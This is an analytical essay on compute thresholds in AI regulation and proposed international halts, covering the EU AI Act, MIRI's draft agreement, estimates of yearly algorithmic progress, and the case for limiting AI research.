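# Algorithmic Progress and the Case for Verifying Limits on AI Research

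## Compute limits, AI halts and algorithmic progress

A compute limit is a rule that applies to an AI model based on how much computation was used to train it. Some compute limits require the developer to report the model, test it or guard it against theft. Others, which appear in proposals for international agreements, would ban the training altogether. Such a ban is usually part of a halt, an agreement to stop building more capable general AI systems for a set time or until certain conditions are met.

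Compute limits become less effective over time because researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less computation, a trend called algorithmic progress. If the limit stays fixed, developers who obey it can still build better models each year. Some authors conclude that a halt meant to last must restrict AI research as well as AI training. Such a rule would be more intrusive and probably harder to check.

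### How developers train a model

Today's general AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength called its weight. Training software sets the weights automatically by feeding the network examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights to reduce those errors, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples.

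The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research for governments, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the network learns general patterns from a vast and varied body of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the network, either with further examples of the desired kind or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. For most of the past decade, capability rose mainly because developers made their training runs larger. The report finds that since the start of 2025, more of the improvement has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer during use.

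Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Because the teacher must already exist, distillation cannot directly push the best models further, but it does spread their abilities to other models with little compute. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who made highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art model.

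### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works.

The totals are huge, so people write them as powers of ten: 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and ten times as much as 10^24. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer developers two ways to estimate the figure. One starts from the hardware: multiply the number of chips by the running time in seconds, by the chip's top speed, and by the fraction of that speed the chips reached on average. The other starts from the model. For a common type of language model,

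C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The six comes from one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token as the data passes forward through the network, and about twice that on the way back, when the software works out how to adjust the weights. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training data therefore took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

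The hardware method makes the larger numbers easier to grasp. An H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, has a top speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, one H100 would need more than six centuries to perform 10^25 operations, and 10,000 of them would need a little over three weeks. Because chips differ in speed, rules and estimates often express hardware capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100.

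There is no agreed standard for which operations to include when counting training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*. EU law counts more, including post-training and the generation of artificial training data.

### Why regulators chose compute

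A model's capability depends on three inputs: compute, data and algorithms (the design of the network and the procedure that trains it). The effect of compute is the best documented. As developers increase training compute, along with parameters and data, the model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve, a pattern known as a scaling law. Performance on real tasks also improves, but less predictably.

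Compute, algorithms and data can partly substitute for one another. A better network design or a cleaner dataset can give the same result with fewer operations, and a developer with plenty of chips can use less efficient methods. A regulator could in principle limit capability by restricting any of the three, but algorithms and data are hard to control. An algorithm may fit on a few pages, or an engineer may remember it and take it to a new job, and a dataset can be copied as easily as any other file.

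Compute is easier to regulate, for reasons given in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. It is measurable, so a rule can set a numerical threshold. Developers can estimate it before training begins, whereas capabilities cannot be tested until a model exists. Others can check the figure afterwards. Because the largest training runs cost millions of dollars and usually rely on specialised hardware, a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies.

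Hardware matters most for a halt. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain, and running them takes a lot of power. Purchases, power use and heat are physical traces that an outsider can look for without the developer's cooperation. It is hard to think of a comparable trace for a new idea about network design.

Training compute is still only a proxy for risk. Some specialised models, such as those that predict protein structure, need very little of it compared with a large language model, and a few of them could be dangerous if misused. Training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model, which can add capability after training. The law article advises using a threshold as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and keeping a way to update it.

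### Thresholds that trigger duties and thresholds that forbid

The European Union's AI Act uses compute in roughly that way. *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it classes such a model as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. A company may still train a model at 10^26 FLOP if it meets these obligations.

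The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026. *Article 51* also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, such as "algorithmic improvements". Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission had not committed to any change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The United States had a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked.

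*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. It would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take about four years to reach the forbidden level, but only about two weeks to reach the level that requires approval.

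| | EU AI Act | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Above it | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Training forbidden |
| Below it | Lighter duties for general-purpose models, with 10^23 FLOP as a rough lower mark | Approval and monitoring down to 10^22 FLOP |
| Status | In force | Proposal |

Mistakes in setting a compute threshold are more serious under a ban than under the EU's rules. An EU provider that thinks its model is harmless despite its size can argue this to the Commission, and the extra duties lapse if the Commission agrees. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk class if it matches the most advanced models. The EU threshold is therefore a first guess that officials can correct model by model. If a ban's threshold is too high, it permits the systems the agreement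 exists to prevent, and officials who discover this after a training run has finished are too late to stop it.

Time also affects the two kinds of threshold differently. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were about to cross the EU threshold, because developers keep making their training runs bigger. If everyone obeyed a ban, no model would cross its threshold, but models trained within the permitted compute would become a problem as they grew more capable.

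### Algorithmic progress and how to measure it

Algorithmic progress is improvement in algorithms or data that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. A single innovation is usually measured by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If an old method needs 3 × 10^24 FLOP to reach some test score and a new method needs 10^24, the gain is 3. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would prohibit training a model to that score with the old method but allow it with the new one.

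Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, represents this as a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. Each method has a rising line, and a better method's line is further to the left. Its line is also higher at any given amount of compute. A developer who adopts the new method without adding compute gets a model that would previously have taken three times as much, and researchers say that developer has three times the "effective compute". The graph is a simplification because the lines need not be parallel, as an innovation may help more in a large training run than in a small one.

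Even modest-looking innovations can bring substantial gains. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, many techniques applied after pre-training, such as fine-tuning or better prompting, improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some match an increase of more than twentyfold. The overall pace of algorithmic progress is much disputed. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to fiftyfold.

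The term "algorithmic progress" is a little misleading because it normally includes improvements in data. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the recent gains, as developers have moved from raw web pages to text that they filter heavily, or generate with other models, to suit the tasks they care about. Distillation also belongs in this category. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and used about 3% of the teacher's training compute, a roughly thirtyfold gain. This saves compute for whoever trains the student, but the figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

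EU accounting leaves out some of the compute behind these savings. Under the European Commission guidelines, a developer that distils a model counts the operations that produce the teacher's outputs, unless those outputs are public, but not the compute that trained the teacher. The developer also leaves out exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, on the ground that it improves the model only through lessons people have learnt. This is sensible for a law that sorts models into classes, but it leaves a gap in a halt, because the uncounted experiments reduce the compute needed to train the next model.

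Whether the gap is serious depends partly on where the gains come from. If they depend on large experiments, a limit on chips would slow research as well as training, and a separate rule about research might be largely unnecessary. But if they come mostly from ideas that a small team can test on ordinary hardware, a limit on chips would barely affect them. So one question is whether a lasting halt must restrict research at all. Another is whether states that agreed to restrict AI research could verify each other's compliance, that is, gain justified confidence that the others were keeping the rules.

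## Why a fixed compute limit weakens over time

The case for restricting AI research as well as AI training comes down to a short argument:

1. Some level of AI capability is too dangerous for anyone to build yet.
2. The training compute it takes to reach that level falls by some factor, g, each year.
3. A fixed limit therefore fails from below. Sooner or later, developers can build the dangerous system without exceeding the limit.
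4. Governments can lower the limit, but only as far as inspectors can find the clusters of chips that would break it.
5. A lasting halt must therefore slow g itself, by restricting the research that makes training more efficient.

How fast the required compute falls and how small a cluster inspectors can find are empirical questions. Whether a capability is too dangerous is partly empirical, but it also depends on how much risk people will accept, and someone who thinks the risk is small or worth taking can reject the argument on that basis. Unless progress stalls first, the required compute will eventually fall below the smallest cluster inspectors can find, and a fixed limit will fail. The case for limiting research is less secure than it looks, because it assumes that governments can reduce g, the rate of algorithmic progress. If they can't, the same premises suggest that a halt can only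 be temporary.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a training threshold works only if training advanced models requires large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. More efficient training undermines both conditions. A single failure could be enough to defeat the limit, since a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few. Once such a model exists, its owner has no reliable way to prove to another state that every copy has been deleted.

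### The numbers in the MIRI draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues describes a coalition led by the United States and China, and a halt that could last for decades. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, and limit undeclared clusters to 16 H100-equivalents. Models that already existed when the agreement began could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. Many of those models originally took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and anyone can download the weights of some of them.

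Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip cutoff to fit the training thresholds. They assume the chips run at half their top speed in an 8-bit number format. At that rate, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second and reach 10^22 FLOP in about 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in about two years. These times are half those given earlier for sixteen H100s because the chip works about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit format. The 10^23 FLOP limit on retraining older models looks easier to break, because the same chips would pass it in about ten weeks.

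The ban starts slightly below the frontier of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art at the time, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the threshold below that partly as a buffer against algorithmic progress.

### How long the buffer lasts

Suppose a capability takes C0 FLOP today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g every year. After t years it takes

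C(t) = C0 / g^t.

Setting C(t) equal to the limit, L, and solving for t gives the time until the limit fails:

t = log(C0 / L) / log(g).

If g = 3, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year and 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP in two. After 4.2 years it will take 10^22 FLOP, and a developer could train a model with that capability without telling anyone. The table shows how long the required compute takes to fall by three different factors. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60, and 1.6 serves here as a low case. The next two sections assess the evidence for these values.

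| Yearly factor g | Tenfold fall (10^25 to 10^24 FLOP) | Sixteenfold fall (16 chips to 1) | Hundredfold fall (10^24 to 10^22 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 4.9 years | 5.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 1.0 year | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 0.7 years | 1.1 years |

For DeepSeek-V3 the buffer is thin. At g = 3, a developer could match it within the 10^24 limit after a single year.

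Undeclared clusters also become more useful. Take a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today, which sixteen H100s could perform in two years. If g is 3, those chips could do the job in eight months after one year of progress, in under three months after two, and in about a week after 4.2 years. By then one H100 could perform the necessary operations in about four months, though memory would be a further constraint. In Barnett's limiting case, a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model, and he thinks limits on compute would probably be unworkable by that point.

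The time a limit lasts grows only with the logarithm of its safety margin, so making the limit ten times stricter adds about two years at g = 3 and about seven months at g = 60. Nobody knows C0 for a dangerous capability, so the formula can convert a margin into years but can't predict when a limit will fail.

That is still enough to test Barnett's claim that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The arithmetic supports "a few months" only if g is near the top of his range or the dangerous capability already needs little more compute than the limit allows. If it needs ten times the limit and g = 3, governments would have about two years.

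All these figures assume that g stays constant, which is doubtful, so the formula is best read as a guide to what happens if research carries on much as before. A halt would keep researchers from running large experiments and would probably drive away investment, so g might fall even if research remained legal. It might also fall if the easiest improvements run out. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up progress further. They add that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Combined with g = 3, this would cut the cost of a given capability to about a quarter each year.

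### Sudden jumps and new paradigms

The steady erosion of a fixed compute limit is one of three dangers that Scher and colleagues see in continued research. They take g to be 3 and point out that the smallest cluster worth monitoring shrinks at the same rate. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022, which at that pace would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. If the trend continued long enough, ordinary home computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to do so anyway.

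They also worry about a sudden jump. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given performance 7.2-fold. That is almost two years of progress at g = 3 and about four years at g = 1.6, so a jump upsets plans more when progress is otherwise slow. The transformer's gain shouldn't be added to an average that already includes it, but officials can't use an average to predict whether the next jump will come this year. Steady progress would at least give them some warning that the agreement was becoming unstable.

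The remaining danger is a different approach to AI that needs far less compute than deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). Scher and colleagues observe that people learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that more data-efficient algorithms exist. This doesn't imply that anyone is about to find them, and Barnett treats the possibility of a new approach as more speculative than ordinary algorithmic progress. The rise of deep neural networks is a partial precedent. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) doubts that any forecast of the returns to compute made before deep neural networks would have held after 2012.

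The argument for restricting research doesn't depend on jumps or new paradigms, because steady progress would also defeat a fixed limit. But jumps and new paradigms do affect how much notice governments would get, and they make mistakes harder to undo. A government can confiscate chips but can't make people forget a published algorithm, and Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

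### The lead of the largest developers

More efficient training also helps the companies that already have the most compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects, which they adapt from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The "access effect" is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The "performance effect" is that every developer gets better performance for the same money.

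In this model, a developer's spending i buys b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h reflects the price of hardware. Those operations produce performance p = f_a(b), where f_a reflects the efficiency of the algorithms. Both functions improve over time for every developer, so a company that spends a hundred times as much as its rival stays ahead and reaches each new capability first. By the time a smaller company can train a model with some dangerous capability, the leader already has a more powerful one.

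This gives governments some reassurance under ordinary regulation, because they can concentrate on a few large companies and use the delay before others catch up. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* (Heim and Pilz) calls this delay a "critical period", in which the leading companies can warn governments and use their better models to build defences. If a capability is especially hard to defend against, governments could also try to lengthen the delay by limiting access to compute.

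A halt removes most of this reassurance. The model assumes that each developer's spending on compute stays constant, that everyone shares the improvements and that performance has no ceiling. If nobody may train above 10^24 FLOP, the richest company gains nothing from being able to afford more, and its lead over a smaller rival shrinks. Its lead over a covert project, one hidden from the other parties to the agreement, could disappear. The performance effect also becomes part of the problem, because it makes models within the limit more capable each year. If the danger is that a system escapes human control, it matters little whether its developer is ahead.

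Some of the advantage would last for a while, because the MIRI draft lets people keep running models from before the halt. A state with a model trained on 10^26 FLOP could keep using it for defence. New models trained within the 10^24 FLOP limit would match it after about four years at g = 3, or a little over one year at g = 60.

### Lowering the limit on a schedule

One alternative to restricting research is to lower the limit as fast as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a global "pause button", accepts that any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. It recommends that regulators be able to revise the threshold quickly and that they use tests of models' capabilities to set it.

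Under the MIRI draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could change the training thresholds or the 16-chip line immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agreement's Executive Council approved it. The United States and China, the council's first two members, would each have a veto.

Even with fast decisions, the limit can usefully fall only as far as inspectors can detect violations. If the 16-chip line has to fall threefold a year, it drops below a single H100 in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues suggest that the line might have to come down to 8 chips, which would offset less than eight months of algorithmic progress at g = 3. They chose 16 partly because clusters become harder to find as they get smaller. Once inspectors can no longer find violations, lowering the limit further constrains only those who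 would comply without inspection.

Officials would also need to know g. The draft provides for monitoring training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to give them some idea of how algorithms are improving, but a covert project would keep its best methods out of those runs. Another option is to define the limit in "effective compute", so that it tightens automatically as algorithms improve, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute.

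According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, periodic updates to a compute limit could keep up with progress if more efficient pre-training were the only change. But developers keep adding new kinds of training, with different returns. OpenAI's o1, which the company trained to reason at length before answering, scored 77% on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks that o1 was probably built from GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. A schedule of updates based on earlier pre-training trends would not have accounted for this gain.

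A schedule for lowering the limit could still be worth having. If g turns out to be about 1.6, the schedule could keep pace with algorithmic progress for several years before the clusters became too small to find. If g is 10 or more, it would keep pace for about a year.

### Shrinking the chip stock

Governments could instead destroy AI chips or stop making them. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in this option, because without chips or factories, a country that abandoned the agreement might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for a dangerous system, which would give others time to intervene. They prefer to keep the chips and monitor them so that people could go on using existing AI models, but they allow for a cap on yearly chip production.

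The long delay lasts only if algorithms don't improve. If a state destroyed 99% of its chips, a training run on the remainder would at first take a hundred times as long. Algorithmic progress would cancel that out in 4.2 years at g = 3 and in just over a year at g = 60. Destroying declared chips also leaves hidden ones intact. Scher and colleagues argue, in another context, that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total.

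Scarcer chips might also lower g by slowing research, which would make a separate rule about research less necessary. However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress, and it recommends combining caps with other measures, such as legal frameworks. A cap that tight would in effect restrict research, but it would be easier to verify than a ban on ideas because inspectors could count chips.

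### Using thresholds only as a first filter

Some critics think it is a mistake to rely so heavily on compute in the first place. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so any fixed compute limit is likely to fail. She gives examples of small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and easily beats the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

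These comparisons are weaker evidence about training compute than they seem, because they include parameter counts but not the amount of training data. Still, Hooker's broader point supports the premise that fixed limits go out of date. *Small models, big threats* (2026) similarly describes capabilities spreading from large AI systems to compact models that run on consumer devices, although running a model on such a device is much easier than training one.

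Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index that combines compute with other measures, and examine the top 5 to 10%. Epoch AI also thinks compute will remain useful for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, since new capabilities will probably keep appearing first where developers spend the most.

A percentile rule makes sense for a regulator that wants to know which models to test, but it is a poor fit for a halt. It always selects some models, whether they are harmless or catastrophic, and its standard rises as models improve. Once a ban caps training compute, many developers may be training right at the limit, so the largest users of compute are no longer the obvious place to look for new capabilities. Most importantly, the rule only selects models for testing, which can't happen until a model exists. Someone who believes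 that a company can safely contain a dangerous model until the test results arrive has little need for a ban on training. Barnett and Scher and colleagues don't believe this, so they want to stop the training itself, along with some research to keep the limit on training meaningful.

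## Estimates of algorithmic progress from released models

Most estimates of g, the yearly factor by which the required training compute falls, are observational. Researchers infer g from data on models that companies have already released. For each model they need a release date, an estimate of training compute and some measure of capability, and only the date is easy to get. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and most tests become too easy within a year or two, so few tests cover a long enough period to show a trend.

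### Lines through the cheapest models

The simpler method starts with a capability level, such as a score of 30 on some index. The researcher finds the first model to reach that level, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The researcher plots these models' compute on a logarithmic scale against their dates. The points form a descending line, and its slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level. The researcher repeats this for other levels and combines the slopes.

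Aaron Scher, lead author of the MIRI draft agreement, did this for models from 2023 to 2025. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests. He found that the compute needed to reach a given score fell about 60-fold a year, based on a weighted mean of his estimates with weights he chose by judgement. The median was 16-fold. Taking earlier research into account as well, he guessed that the fall over the following year would be 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

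The 60-fold figure depends heavily on one of the nine capability levels used to calculate it, where the compute requirement appeared to fall about 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the weighted mean would be about 25-fold. Epoch AI regards such results as dubious outliers and prefers the median, though it thinks they also cast some doubt on the method.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried the same approach with a different measure of capability. Their slopes ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, and they left the method in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. One of the problems they describe involves GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would be a 244 million-fold gain a year. More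 likely, Grok 4 used far more compute than a model of its quality needed.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the choice of capability level could also change the estimate of algorithmic progress by around a factor of ten. Early models can reach an easy level with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little. They might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a hard level, in which case algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the progress.

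### Statistical models of compute and time

The alternative is to use all the models at once. The researcher writes an equation relating capability to compute and release date, fits it to the data, and credits algorithms with the improvement that compute doesn't explain.

The best-known example is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. They studied how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text in two standard collections. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.4. People usually round the factor to 3. A later calculation with updated data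 widened this range to between 1.5 and 64. A similar study of image classifiers found a halving time of nine months.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, sets out the equation behind the 2024 estimate:

L = E + A / (P × q_P)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

Here L is the model's prediction error, P is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model was. The fit determines the constants A, B, α and β. The two q terms stand for algorithmic quality. If q_D doubles, a model learns as much from half the data. The 2024 paper assumed that both q terms grow exponentially over time and are the same for all developers at any given date.

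Whitfill objects to that last assumption because developers differ, and they choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. Suppose a company with excellent algorithms trains a leading model on a modest dataset, while a rival with weaker algorithms uses an enormous one to keep up. Someone comparing the two would see little improvement from the extra data, so they would underestimate the effect of data and attribute too much progress to the passage of time. If the companies with the best algorithms also had the largest datasets, the error would go the other way. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

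Whitfill doesn't know which situation is closer to the truth. His one clue is that controlled training experiments put β at about 0.37, whereas the 2024 paper estimated about 0.04. Since the estimated growth rate is inversely proportional to β, the paper's rate could be nine times too high. A threefold yearly fall would then really be about 1.13-fold, and a tenfold safety margin would last 19 years instead of two. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the studies could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 paper, accepts in his newsletter for Epoch AI that the objection is potentially devastating.

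The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues avoids part of this problem by estimating the effect of compute separately. They began by placing 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests and allowing for the difficulty of each test. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(F) + b,

where F is training compute, k is the capability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, which share a training recipe. With k known, they could calculate b for every model and see how fast it rose among the most capable ones. On average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the required compute fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

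This estimate of k comes from only twelve models, in three generations of Meta's Llama. The estimated yearly factor is 5 for the first generation, 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1. Their confidence intervals together span 1 to 50. The Llama 3.1 figure is higher because additional compute seems to improve capability less in that family, so more of the overall improvement is attributed to algorithms. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from every model with known compute, they got about 3. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gave 20, with an interval of 7 to 40. Both alternatives use more models, but compute and algorithms improved together over the period, so their effects are hard to separate.

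Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied similar reasoning to a more practical measure of capability. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates a model's "time horizon", the time a person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much the time horizon lengthens with extra compute within two model families, then calculated how fast algorithms must have improved to account for the rest of the historical trend. The result was a 3.5-fold improvement a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37. They caution that the two families may not represent others.

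Prices provide a partial check on the training estimates. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running a model to reach a given test score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. Part of the fall came from cheaper hardware and stronger competition. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at models whose weights anyone can download and run, because sellers have less room to mark these up. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3-fold a year. This is similar to several of the training estimates, but it measures the efficiency of running models, which can improve without any fall in training compute. A developer can even use extra training compute to make a model cheaper to run.

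| Estimate | Data | Yearly factor | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | about 3 | 1.8 to 6.4; later 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Capability scale from 38 tests | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, ordinary regression | Same scale | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, fitted lines | Same scale | 10 | 2 to 400 |
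| MIRI, fitted lines | Models from 2023–2025 | 60 weighted, 16 median | 2 to 200 around an overall guess of 20 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons | 3.5 | 2 to 37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prices for running models, 2024–2025 | about 3 | none given for the adjusted figure |

The newsletter's best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, is Ho's own judgement from February 2026. It covers all training compute, and he says it could change from one day to the next. He believes progress is at least several-fold a year mainly because different methods all support that conclusion. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that took about the same training compute and scored far higher on a broad test of knowledge. The comparison implies 2- to 5-fold progress a year.

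Research later in 2026 has mostly reused these numbers. In August, Barnett took his range of 3 to 60 from three of them, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October, still uses the 2024 paper's rate as an input. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of the group's research up to September, contains no newer overall estimate. Policymakers may be relying on even older evidence, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 and cites the 2024 paper, whose data end before reasoning models appeared.

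### Why the figures disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. The 2024 paper covers only pre-training. The newer studies measure the capabilities of finished models, so they pick up some gains from post-training, but developers publish little about how much compute post-training uses. If a company uses a lot of compute on post-training and a researcher counts only pre-training, the extra capability seems to have taken no extra compute. The gains can be large. The newsletter cites an estimate that the gains from early reasoning models were equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in training compute on some science and maths tests. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, which estimates of training compute don't include.

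Differences between developers are another source of error, and they can be far larger than a year of progress. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effects of compute, industry-wide progress and company-specific advantages. Some companies used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small developers did, and within a single company, some models could be 41 times as efficient as others. With gaps this wide, the slope of a fitted line can depend on which company released the earliest model in the data.

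Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress cut the required compute 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. Spread evenly, that would be about 3.5-fold a year, close to several of the other estimates. However, they sorted the models into three periods, and models from the last one, which began in July 2024, were no more efficient on this measure than those from the middle one. The analysis also leaves out reasoning models, so it misses a major advance from late 2024.

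The same data can support much higher estimates. The least compute that any model needed to reach a fairly low score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. These figures describe the most efficient models, while the 7.5-fold figure describes an industry-wide average. The most efficient models matter more for a halt, since a covert project would try to copy the best available method. But their results are also the most sensitive to errors in the compute estimates, because a model whose compute is underestimated can easily look like a record.

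Developers may also train models to do well on particular tests without making them much better at anything else. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing models' scores on tests that leading companies report with their scores on tests those companies don't report. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported tests, on a scale where the best models gain 0.55 units a year. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

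Progress seems uneven across subjects, though. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of models to estimate roughly the best score attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tests, limits estimated from earlier models still fitted later ones well, but in maths the attainable score kept rising. This is hard to reconcile with a single rapid rate of progress for all capabilities. Mertens and colleagues also found faster shared progress in maths, at 11-fold over the period they studied. The compute needed for a dangerous capability might fall quickly if many developers work on it, or slowly if they don't, and we can't tell which from an average over popular tests.

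### Better data and distillation

If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho points out that their designs are not different enough to make that plausible. Scale-dependent innovations, whose benefits grow as training runs get larger, may explain part of the estimated gain. Better data probably explains another large part.

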